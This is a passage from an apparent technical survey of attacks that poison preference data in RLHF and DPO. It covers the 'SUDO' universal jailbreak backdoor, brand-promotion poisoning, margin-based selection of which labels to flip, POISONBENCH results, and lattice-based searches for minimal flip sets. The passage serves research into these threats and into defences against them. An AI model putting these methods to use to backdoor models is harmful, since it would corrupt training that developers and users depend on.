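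Part of this knowledge is easy to replace. When a public moderation model replaced the clean reward model in the quality filter, the poisoned model's answers were slightly longer, at 90.76 tokens, and only 8.31% were harmful. The harm figure may be too low, because it was measured with a moderation model from the same family. An annotator might not need a model at all. Someone who reads two answers can tell which is longer and whether they are about equally good, so a rule such as "when it is close, choose the longer one" would approximate RankPoison without any calculation.

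The harder problem for annotators is that they rank only the pairs they receive. According to Wu and colleagues, 70 people annotated the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so 4 of them could poison nearly 6% of it if they falsified every label. But if they flipped only the closely matched pairs that RankPoison selects, at most a quarter of their pairs would qualify. To flip 5% of the dataset, they would need to control at least 20% of the labels, or 14 of the 70 annotators. To flip 3%, the minimum effective dose, they would need 9. Even then, they would have to flip every pair that passed the filter, including those with small differences in length, which should make each flip less effective.

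Promotion needs far fewer flips but depends on particular pairs. The method is easy to carry out because an annotator could recognise copies of a target answer without any technical knowledge. But if the 90 most useful pairs were spread evenly among 70 annotators, 4 conspirators would receive about 5 of them. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew only part of the dataset and found that success declined fairly slowly, but they ran this test on the robots and Atari games, not on language models.

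Unlike a dishonest annotator, the publisher of a preference dataset or an intruder who can edit the file before training can read every pair, train a reward model on the original labels and use it to choose which labels to flip. The published results for RankPoison and for promotion therefore apply much better to a publisher or intruder than to an annotator.

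## From a corrupted reward model to the language model

Users never interact with a reward model directly, so false rankings affect them only if training against the corrupted reward model also changes the language model. That step can fail. In BadGPT the backdoor carried over almost completely, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment with the word "How", the reward model learned the trigger much more precisely than the language model did.

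### Why a high reward may have no effect

DPO relies on the fact that the model that best meets the PPO goal, here called $\pi^*$, gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. The odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are therefore

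$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a corrupted reward model scores answers that recommend the Larkwell pen 2 points higher than all other answers, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of a recommendation then rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. How often the trained model recommends the pen still depends on how often the reference model did.

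| Recommendations by the reference model | Recommendations by the best possible model | Expected recommendations in 40,000 answers from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 40 |

The middle column assumes that training finds the best possible model, but PPO only approximates it because it learns from answers the language model writes during training. If the model never recommends the pen, the reward model never scores a recommendation, and PPO has nothing to reinforce. If the model recommends the pen in one in a million answers, the chance that any of 40,000 answers recommends it is about 4%. At one in a thousand, about 40 answers do, and each one makes further recommendations more likely.

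PPO can still reach a rare kind of answer gradually if small steps towards it also earn more reward. For example, it can reach long answers by reinforcing slightly longer ones, then even longer ones. This probably helped RankPoison. There are fewer intermediate steps towards including a brand name, since an answer either contains it or doesn't.

The penalty also limits the effect. If $\beta$ were 1 in the same illustration, the odds would rise only 7.4-fold, and the probability of a recommendation would go from 0.1% to 0.7%. But lowering the penalty would not solve the sampling problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best possible model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model can produce.

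Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much a trait spreads. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers to a prompt that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, $m_0$ the average over the rest, and $Z$ the average over all of them. In the best possible model, the share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

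The trait spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When the reference model almost never shows the trait, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears. That holds for moderate rewards, but the first row of the table shows that an extreme reward can, in theory, partly compensate. The averages also give great weight to very high rewards, so a few exceptionally high-scoring answers with the trait can make it spread even if most answers with the trait score poorly.

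### A trigger for any prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* tested both the reward model and the language model trained against it. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. Rando and Tramèr wanted one trigger, the word "SUDO", to do this for any request, including requests on subjects the poisoned data didn't cover. Without the trigger, the model should still refuse.

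Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the model's answers, as the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF did. The annotator puts SUDO at the end of a prompt, receives two answers from a model and marks the more harmful one as better, but cannot write the answers. During PPO, the reward model takes over scoring what the language model writes, so the annotator can affect those scores only through the rankings they have already falsified.

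The researchers simulated this with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. They chose pairs at random, added SUDO to the prompts and swapped the labels. They used the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, and first instruction-tuned each model on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, including those in the poisoned pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the original annotators preferred.

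| Poison rate | Flipped pairs (approximate) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
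| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

A score below 50% means that the trigger reversed the usual order more often than not, and 212 flipped pairs were enough to cause this. The attack had so much effect partly because every training pair with SUDO had a flipped label. Rando and Tramèr report diminishing returns above a poisoning rate of 5%. Few judgements were left to reverse by then, since a reward model that is right 74% of the time would still be right 26% of the time if all its judgements were reversed.

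The researchers also tried poisoning only the pairs with the largest margins according to a clean reward model, the opposite of RankPoison's choice. This had no consistent advantage over poisoning random pairs. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the 7B reward model scored 49.1% with the trigger, compared with 42.5% for random pairs, where a lower score is better for the attacker. At 3%, it scored 29.0%, compared with 38.2%. Six other triggers, one of them a single dollar sign, had similar effects.

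### What survived PPO

Rando and Tramèr then trained language models of both sizes with PPO against poisoned 7B reward models. They gave each model 224 test prompts, with and without SUDO, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed SUDO from the prompts before scoring so that only the answers could affect the score. SUDO had no effect on unpoisoned models.

With one pass through the data, language models of both sizes showed the backdoor only once the poison rate reached 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. The 7B reward model was almost as badly corrupted at 4% as at 5%, so testing the reward model alone would not have predicted which language model had the backdoor.

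The number of prompts with the trigger helps explain the difference. At a 5% poisoning rate, PPO uses about 2,130 prompts that contain SUDO. If the language model writes one answer to each, it produces far fewer than the 40,000 answers in the illustration, and a kind of answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about twice. More poison strengthens the reward model's bias and also gives PPO more chances to find answers that earn the false reward.

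Two changes allowed the backdoor to appear in the 7B model at a poison rate of 3%. One was a second pass of PPO through the data. Over the two passes, the model was trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, more than in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts used in PPO. This is consistent with the 7B reward model being less corrupted at 3% than at 5%. The other change was to poison only prompts about murder. The resulting backdoor worked well on that topic but had limited effect on others.

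Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on two assumptions: that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts for PPO, so that SUDO appears in both, and that nobody checks the labels. If the developer used other prompts for PPO, the language model would not encounter SUDO there, and the reward model's false preference would not affect its training. Both assumptions hold in the procedure Anthropic described for HH-RLHF, where one person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. If different people did these two tasks, an annotator could still add the trigger but would not control the ranking.

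Rando and Tramèr also report that the poison did not lower the average reward of answers to prompts without the trigger. That reward measured harmlessness, and a model can be harmless without being useful. In the samples they print, the unpoisoned 7B model answered one prompt with "Sorry, what?", and both models trained with 10% poison answered some ordinary prompts with only dots. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF training could produce useless text. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so it is unclear how the attack would work in better training.

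They think a poisoning rate of 5% is probably impractical for an attacker, and suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest annotators disagree so often. However, even 0.5% was enough to corrupt the reward models. The resistance appeared only at the PPO stage, so it more likely depends on which answers the language model samples and how often it encounters the trigger.

### How choosing the best answer amplifies a bias

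Best-of-N selection is an alternative to PPO for using a reward model's scores. The language model generates N answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. A developer can give the highest-scoring answer straight to the user, or train the language model on the highest-scoring answers and repeat the process.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes small differences in reward matter more. Suppose the rewards of ordinary answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and naming the Larkwell adds 0.5. If one random answer of each kind is compared, the one that names the pen wins 64% of the time, which is only a moderate bias. But 6.7% of the answers that name the pen score above 2, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the ratio of answers that name the pen to those that don't is almost three times as high among these top answers as it is overall.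 Above a score of 3, it is 4.6 times as high. The more answers the model writes, the higher the winning score tends to be, and the more the small bonus affects which answer is selected.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that a particular answer wins. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$ in one attempt, and $F$ the probability that one attempt scores no higher than $y$. If no two different answers have the same reward, then

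$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F^n - (F-p)^n \approx n\,p\,F^{\,n-1}$$

where the approximation holds for rare answers. The factor $n$ reflects the number of attempts in which $y$ can appear, and $F^{n-1}$ is the chance that it then beats the other $n-1$ answers. The table applies the approximation to 32 attempts.

| Share of other answers that $y$ outscores | Change in how often $y$ appears |
| --- | --- |
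| 80% | Falls to 0.03 times |
| 90% | Rises 1.2 times |
| 95% | Rises 6.5 times |
| 99% | Rises 23 times |
| All | Rises 32 times |

An answer thus has to outscore about 89% of the others to keep its share, so it can have an above-average reward and still become rarer. One round can make an answer at most 32 times as common, but the effect compounds over repeated rounds. If a kind of answer always won and retraining copied the winners perfectly, it would go from 1% of answers to 28% after one round and to almost 100% after two.

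This amplification can happen even when annotators are honest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write better answers when it used a certain keyword, and had another model rank the answers by quality. Because answers with the keyword tended to rank higher, their share rose from 20% to 60% as the number of attempts grew from 1 to 16, and from 19.4% to 100% with PPO.

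### Planting a brand through preference pairs

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used best-of-N selection to make a model praise or criticise a named company, organisation or group. Their attacker adds complete preference pairs, including the text of the answers, to a public dataset but cannot control how the developer uses them. The attack has no trigger, so it aims to change answers to any prompt.

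The attack requires answers that mention the target. For prompts already in the dataset, the researchers had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite the preferred answer to mention the target favourably or unfavourably. They then built three kinds of pair. The table shows these for an attack that aims to promote a brand, with the number of pairs added to each dataset. The datasets are SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

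| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What the pair teaches | Added to SHP | Added to HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praises the brand | The original rejected answer | To favour mentions of the brand | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Praises the brand | Criticises the brand | To favour praise over criticism | 750 | 500 |
| The original rejected answer | Criticises the brand | To favour no mention over criticism | 750 | 500 |

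The added pairs amounted to 1.0% of the original 349,000 pairs in SHP and 4.6% of the 44,000 in HH-RLHF. The poison also affected instruction tuning, because the researchers trained the language model on the preferred answers. They added 2,000 poisoned answers to the 39,000 for SHP (5.1%) and 1,000 to the 44,000 for HH-RLHF (2.3%). Both models were FLAN-T5, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model.

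The poison did not lower the reward models' accuracy on clean pairs, which stayed at about 72% for HH-RLHF and 73% for SHP. On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original preferred answer in 22% of cases on average, and the poisoned reward models did so in 88%. On SHP, the share rose from 65% to 90%. The increase on SHP is smaller because even the clean reward model usually scored PaLM 2's answers above the best Reddit answer.

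When the researchers left out the pairs with criticism, the poisoned reward models almost always scored an answer that mentioned the target above the original preferred answer, even if it expressed the wrong opinion. The reward models were also not entirely specific to the brand. When the attack promoted Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original in 97.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced "Coca Cola" with "Pepsi", it still did so in 86.4%. The reward model had apparently learned to favour promotional remarks about soft drinks, or promotional remarks in general.

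### Three rounds of selection

For each prompt, the language model generated 32 answers. The researchers retrained it on the answer with the highest reward, and repeated this for three rounds. The table covers two of the six targets and shows the percentage of test prompts whose top-ranked answer mentioned the brand with the intended sentiment.

| Dataset | Target | After instruction tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
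| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Praise Coca-Cola | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Criticise Coca-Cola | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Praise Shell | 13.9 | 71.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Criticise Shell | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 |
| SHP | Praise Coca-Cola | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| SHP | Criticise Coca-Cola | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| SHP | Praise Shell | 31.1 | 84.6 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
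| SHP | Criticise Shell | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In all six attempts to plant praise through HH-RLHF, the share ended at 99.5% or more. Five of the six failures were attempts to plant criticism, and the sixth was an attempt to plant praise for Coca-Cola through SHP.

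The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A developer who read a few answers would notice if the chatbot mentioned Coca-Cola in nearly all of them, whatever the question. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might target only certain prompts, but they did not test that. The attack might also be harder to notice if the developer stopped after one round, or if it only partly succeeded.

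The researchers also found that every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of answers already mentioned the target in the intended way after instruction tuning. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions at least that often. Their own results don't support such a strict minimum, because criticism of Shell through HH-RLHF rose from 1.5% to 52.2%, and praise for refugees, another target, rose from 3.1% to 99.7%.

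An attack could also fail despite a biased reward model. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original preferred answer at least 82.8% of the time. The attack to plant praise for Coca-Cola through SHP failed even though this figure was 94.0%. Its starting rate does not easily explain the failure, because the attack to plant praise for refugees through HH-RLHF succeeded from almost the same rate, with a similar reward-model score of 95.4%. One possible reason is that the reward-model test compared each PaLM 2 answer with a single original answer. It did not measure how often the language model's own mentions of Coca-Cola would beat the 31 other answers they competed against during selection.

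All these results come from best-of-N selection with FLAN-T5. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not run PPO, but they expect it to be vulnerable as well because the reward rose throughout their training.

### What each attacker could write

The two attacks give the attacker control over different parts of a preference pair.

| | Rando and Tramèr | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's role | Annotator | Contributor to a public dataset |
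| Prompts | Writes them, with a trigger | Uses existing ones |
| Answers | Chooses between two that a model wrote | Writes new ones with another model |
| Planted behaviour appears | When the trigger is present | On any prompt |
| Training on rewards | PPO | Best of 32, repeated three times |

To plant a brand that no existing answer mentions, an attacker has to write answers rather than only rank them. Rando and Tramèr's attack does not need new answers because HH-RLHF already contains many pairs in which one answer is more harmful than the other.

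Writing answers also helps with the sampling problem if the developer uses the same dataset for instruction tuning. The poisoned answers then teach the language model to mention the brand before selection begins, which gives the corrupted reward model mentions to select. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned models' answers, it selected few that mentioned the target until most of the answers did.

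Rando and Tramèr's language models had also trained on poisoned answers before PPO. This instruction tuning alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on new subjects, so the researchers credit PPO with spreading it. The tuning could still have made the triggered behaviour common enough for PPO to find. Rando and Tramèr write that the attack also works with clean instruction data, but their main experiments used language models trained on the poisoned data. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of a corrupted reward model. Sanderson and colleagues did isolate it in 2026 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a poison rate of 5% produced no meaningful attack success.

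## Falsified rankings in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sampling problem that limits PPO, because it trains the language model on both answers in each preference pair, even if the model would never have written either of them. A false label therefore always changes the probabilities of those two answers. Experiments show mixed results on whether it also changes what the model writes in response to new prompts.

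### What a flipped pair does to the model

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\left[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\right], \qquad m=\beta\left[h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\right]$$

Here $h$ is again the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model, and $m$ replaces the reward model's margin. Training moves against the gradient, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If an annotator falsely prefers the digression on ink to the brief answer about pens, training raises the probability of the digression and lowers that of the brief answer. At the start $m$ is 0 for every pair, so a false label has the same weight in the gradient as a true one.

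Small margins can correspond to large changes in the model. In the earlier example with 50 flipped and 25 honest pairs containing "for my desk", the margin settled at −0.69. In DPO the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds change by −6.9, and the odds shift about 1,000-fold towards the falsely chosen answer. In theory PPO would reach the same result, because DPO is derived from the same objective, but in practice PPO has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it.

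However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's from −38 to −50. The margin is then 0.1 × (−2 + 12), or 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. The model now ranks the chosen answer higher, but it is only about 14% as likely to write that answer as it was before. DPO also has no reward model to apply the annotator's false preference to newly written answers, so any effect on other prompts has to come from how the language model itself generalises.

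### Doses with and without a trigger

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same data, using DPO instead of PPO. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters.

They also compared four ways of choosing which pairs to poison. The simplest was to choose at random. In the second, the attacker trains a model on the clean data with DPO, calculates the margin $m$ for every pair, and poisons the pairs with the largest margins. The third projects each pair's gradient onto the dataset's average gradient and selects the pairs that contribute most in that direction. The fourth starts with the large-margin pairs, groups their prompts by meaning, and takes an equal number from each group so that the poison covers more subjects.

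Choosing by margin worked best. The gradient method beat random choice, but spreading the poison over different subjects did not help. The next table compares random choice with choice by margin. The researchers scored answers to 200 test prompts with a reward model trained on clean data. Each figure is the gap in score between answers without and with the trigger, so a higher number means a stronger backdoor. All columns except the third show results after five passes through the data.

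| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, by margin, two passes | 0.5%, by margin | 1%, by margin | 4%, random | 4%, by margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma | −0.12 | 2.65 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, achieves what otherwise takes 4% to 5%. The best evidence is GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama 2's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes, these averaged 3.42 with 0.5% chosen by margin and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random. On the reward measure, poisoning 0.5% by margin clearly affected all three models, but less than poisoning 4% at random did, and only about half as much on Mistral and Gemma. Poisoning 1% by margin roughly matched or exceeded 4% at random on every model.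 Selecting pairs by margin therefore reduced the poison needed by a factor of about four, and the factor of eight that the paper emphasises holds for one model on one measure.

To achieve this saving, the attacker must calculate the margins, which requires the full dataset and a trained copy of the victim's model. The best pairs to poison also differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset without knowing who will train on it could not rely on this method to work on every model.

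The attack was far weaker without a trigger. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by margin, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which answer is better, so the margin-based attack probably cancelled the safety training rather than teaching the opposite preference. Even a backdoor made from randomly chosen pairs outperformed the attacks without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues call a poison rate of 25% impractical and recommend that developers check prompts for alterations when they collect preferences.

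### Whether DPO is easier to poison than PPO

The evidence shows DPO to be more vulnerable than PPO only when the attacker selects pairs by margin. Pathmanathan and colleagues present DPO as more vulnerable, citing a minimum poison rate of 4% for PPO from Rando and Tramèr's experiments, but DPO also needed about 4% to 5% when they chose pairs at random. PPO and DPO also had similar results when they ran both with 10% of the pairs poisoned at random. Selecting pairs by margin helped the attack on DPO but had given no consistent advantage in Rando and Tramèr's work.

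The researchers suspect that PPO's two steps, first learning a reward and then optimising it, make selection less useful. The two studies also differ in ways that could explain part of the result. Rando and Tramèr compared selected and random pairs by how often the reward model ranked answers wrongly, which ignores the size of the errors. Pathmanathan and colleagues scored answers that the language model had written. They also trained for up to five passes, while Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs used one or two. After two passes of DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the data produced a strong backdoor only in Gemma.

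Longer training generally strengthened the backdoor, as did a lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. Developers choose both settings for other reasons, usually without knowing that they also affect how much damage a false label can do.

### Twenty-two models and one common phrase

*POISONBENCH* is a benchmark that tests the effects of poisoned preference data on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers first trained most of the models on clean instruction data and introduced the poison only at the DPO stage. The trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt, which ordinary users might well type.

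The benchmark contains two types of attack. The first, content injection, makes the model mention a company or political subject. GPT-4o-mini slightly revised the chosen answer in 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs to include the target, leaving the rejected answer unchanged. The second, alignment deterioration, makes the model worse in one respect when the trigger is present. It uses UltraFeedback, which scores each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To reduce truthfulness, for example, the attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the pairs and marks the less truthful answer as the better one, preferably in pairs whose answers are about equally good overall. RankPoison's quality filter selects pairs for a similar reason. The benchmark has eight scenarios, covering four targets for the first attack and four qualities for the second.

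For content injection, the researchers measured how much more often a poisoned model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did. The table shows the increase with the trigger present, averaged over the targets Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration, for the model families with more than one size.

| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Increase in mentions, in percentage points |
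| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 |

Larger models were more vulnerable in the two Qwen families and less vulnerable in Llama 2, so size alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability. The median increase over all 22 models was about 21 points. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining data, architecture and training methods explain the variation, but they did not isolate the effect of any of these.

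The increases also varied widely between targets. In Mistral, mentions of Starbucks rose by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by 4. In Llama 3.1, mentions of Trump rose by 47 points and mentions of immigration by less than 1. Tesla was the hardest target overall, with an average increase of 16 points, compared with 31 to 35 for each of the other three. An attacker could not infer the likely result for one brand from a test with another, even on the same model.

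Without the trigger, most models mentioned the target at a rate within 2 points of the clean model's. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was an exception. Its mentions of Starbucks rose by 25 points with the trigger and by 16 without it, so most of the poison's effect did not depend on the trigger.

These results support the idea that poisoned data affects a model more directly under DPO. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the instruction data as well as the preference data, but in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned preference pairs alone were enough to make many models insert a chosen name into their responses.

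The researchers also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the attack's effect, and they infer that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. That inference fits a relationship in which each doubling of the poison rate adds about the same amount of effect, so the first poisoned pairs matter most. It would not fit the other common meaning of "log-linear", in which each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the effect by the same factor and small doses do little. Results vary widely between models at a fixed rate of 3%, so no single curve can predict the effect for all of them. The researchers report that backdoors can respond to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a developer who removes one phrase from users' prompts may not have disabled the backdoor.

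### Preferring an answer and writing it

The BenchDoor attack was highly effective with poisoned instruction data but much weaker with DPO. An additional test by Wu and colleagues helps explain why. They took Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already instruction-tuned on HH-RLHF, and trained each for one pass on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. The trigger was any question about AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer took a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view.

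The researchers then checked whether the model gave the negative answer in each poisoned training pair a higher probability than the neutral one. They also had the model write its own answers to new questions about AI and counted how many of the answers were negative.

| Model | Prefers the negative answer in training pairs, before and after DPO | Writes a negative answer to new questions, before and after DPO |
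| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 6.50% → 98.70% | 1.00% → 30.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.30% → 99.60% | 1.00% → 7.00% |

Both models learned the false preference almost perfectly, but fewer than a third of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen2.5's reflected it. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's relative objective may be responsible. Training can satisfy the objective by making the neutral answer very unlikely, while the negative answer may remain too unlikely for the model to generate. Instruction tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the answer in the dataset.

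The two measurements also use different prompts, the first from the training data and the second new. Some of the gap could come from poor generalisation. The models may have learned to prefer those particular negative answers without learning a general dislike of AI. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed to test whether the models also preferred the negative answer in pairs they had not trained on. They ran each test only once per model, which is not enough to say that Pythia is more vulnerable than Qwen2.5.

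DPO sometimes produces stronger effects. In *POISONBENCH*, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size mentioned Starbucks 78 percentage points more often when the trigger was present, although only 3% of its pairs were poisoned. A model can probably learn to mention a name after a fixed sentence more easily than it can learn a negative attitude to a broad topic. But mentions of Trump rose by less than 2 points in the same model, so the type of behaviour is only part of the explanation.

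The distinction between preferring an answer and writing it also matters for attacks through users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues trained on stored ratings, which requires no new answers during training. But users can rate only what the model has already written, so sampling is still a problem when the developer collects the data. The attacker got around this by asking the model to choose at random between two statements.

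Hilel and colleagues measured success with multiple-choice questions. Their results are therefore closer to the first column of the BenchDoor table than to the second, and do not show how often the model would state the planted claim in ordinary conversation. The evidence from Pythia and Qwen2.5 suggests it could do so much less often than it selects the claim in multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing flips as a problem in geometry

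Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked pairs one at a time. An attacker with a precise goal would want to know which combination of flips achieves it with the fewest changes. Yang and colleagues worked this out for a simplified model, the log-linear policy, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

The vector $\psi(x,y)$ lists features of an answer, such as its length or tone, and has a length of at most 1. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. When DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, the denominators cancel and leave the weighted difference in features, $(\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-))\cdot\theta$. By the same algebra as for a linear reward model, flipping pair $i$ shifts the gradient by

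$$v_i = \beta\left(\psi(x_i,y_i^+)-\psi(x_i,y_i^-)\right)$$

This vector doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the attacker can calculate every possible shift before training begins.

The attacker then chooses target weights $\theta^\dagger$. Training ends where the total gradient is zero. With honest labels, the gradient at the target is some other vector, $g^\dagger$, which represents the push of the honest data away from the target. The attacker has to cancel it by finding the smallest set of flips $F$ for which

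$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

In a small invented example, the model has two features, length and formality, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The shifts must add up to (0.16, 0.08), and four pairs are available.

| Pair | Shift in length | Shift in formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Flipping A and B gives exactly the required total. Flipping B, C and D does too, but needs one more flip. With four pairs there are only 16 combinations to check, but with 50 there are about a quadrillion. Yang and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Sometimes no combination works, because the attacker can flip only existing pairs, and each only once.

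A lower bound on the number of flips follows from the lengths of the vectors. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2, so no single shift is longer than $2\beta$. Therefore

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is 12 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 60 flips. Reaching this minimum would require 60 pairs whose answers differ as much as possible, all in exactly the right direction. If the typical difference were 0.5 instead of 2, the minimum would rise to 240. In the example with four pairs, $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is 0.18 and the bound is 0.9, which rules out success with no flips but is too weak to show that two are necessary.

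Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, so more flips may be needed to cancel a given $g^\dagger$. This is compatible with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that a smaller $\beta$ makes poisoning more effective, because $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$. Suppose all pairs are alike, honest annotators always prefer the brief answer, and the attacker wants to change the log-odds between the two answers by 10 in favour of the digression. Without the extra penalty on large weights that Yang and colleagues include, the attacker has to flip a share $\sigma(10\beta)$ of the labels. That is 99% if $\beta$ is 0.5, 73% if it is 0.1 and 62% if it is 0.05, so a smaller $\beta$ requires fewer flips for the same change in the model.

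### Two ways to search for the flips

Yang and colleagues developed two algorithms for choosing the flips. The first is designed to use as few flips as possible. It treats the shifts as steps that generate a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and uses standard methods to find a grid point close to the target. Those methods may repeat or reverse a step, but a label can only be flipped once or left alone. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty for every step. A large penalty prevents repeated steps but can also make the algorithm stop with too few flips, and the researchers prove that no single penalty size works for every dataset.

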